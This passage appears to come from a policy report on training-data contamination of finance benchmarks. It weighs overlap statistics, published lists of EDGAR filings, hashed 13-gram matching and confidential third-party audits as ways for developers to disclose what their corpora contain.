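Reporting a problem may also hurt the developer. Cursor and the Soofi consortium each had to withdraw a result, while Ant Group, which published very little about its training text, had nothing to withdraw. Buyers who judge a developer more harshly for reporting a problem than for disclosing nothing will reward developers who do not look for overlap.

These arguments are strongest against full release and much weaker against overlap statistics. A developer can report that 3% of a benchmark's questions appeared in the training text, and give scores on the rest, while revealing almost nothing about how to build the model. This requires no permission from a publisher, since it reproduces none of the text. It could still cause legal trouble if the benchmark used copyrighted material, but most finance tests use public filings.

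Disclosure could be even simpler in finance, because each filing in EDGAR has a unique identifying number. A developer could publish a list of the filings it used, and test makers could compare it with their own list in minutes. The list would give competitors some information, but nothing about licensed news or analysts' reports. It also wouldn't cover figures that the model learned from those sources. Even so, an evaluator could use it to build a clean subset from filings outside the corpus, which nobody can do reliably now.

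Overlap statistics are harder to produce for private tests, because the developer does not have the questions to search for. The test's owner could send coded versions of the 13-grams in each question, made with a one-way function that turns text into an apparently random string. The developer would apply the same function to its corpus and report the matches, learning only about sequences already in its training text. This method would find exact copies but not semantic duplicates, because changing one word in a 13-gram changes its whole code.

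### Confidential audits

An outside auditor could examine the corpus under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the results. This would protect trade secrets and licensed text, and the auditor could also hold private test questions that the developer should not see. For a finance model, the auditor could

- search for exact questions and semantic duplicates
- check which source filings the corpus contains
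- look for later reports and news that repeat the answers
- compare the model's scores on questions with and without exposure.

A confidential audit could rule out as much contamination as a full release if the auditor has access to the text from every stage of training and enough computing power to search it. An audit limited to summaries or samples chosen by the developer would rule out much less.

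Developers can evidently give an outsider this access, since IBM met the transparency index's criterion that a third party have direct access to the training data. However, the criterion does not require the third party to search for test material, and IBM still did not report overlap.

Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed outside evaluators to work within their companies since October 2026. Permission to study a model or a company's safety work may not include permission to search the training text, so these arrangements count as contamination audits only if their terms allow such searches. Each company could settle this by publishing whether evaluators may run their own searches and which stages of training they may search.

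Audits also give up one advantage of public data, which is that anyone can examine it. The Soofi consortium's own monitoring missed the GPQA questions, and outsiders found them by reading the dataset. An auditor with a fixed list of tests and a 13-gram search might have missed them too. Audit results would also go out of date quickly, because a new test or a further round of training would require a new search. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues more broadly that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust that public transparency does.

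Combining the two approaches would suit most domain corpora better than using either alone. The developer could publish dates, a list of public filings and overlap statistics, and let an auditor search the licensed text. In Ant Group's case, publishing that information alone would be a large improvement. If the list included none of the filings behind Finance Agent, exposure during continued training could explain much less of the model's gain on that test.
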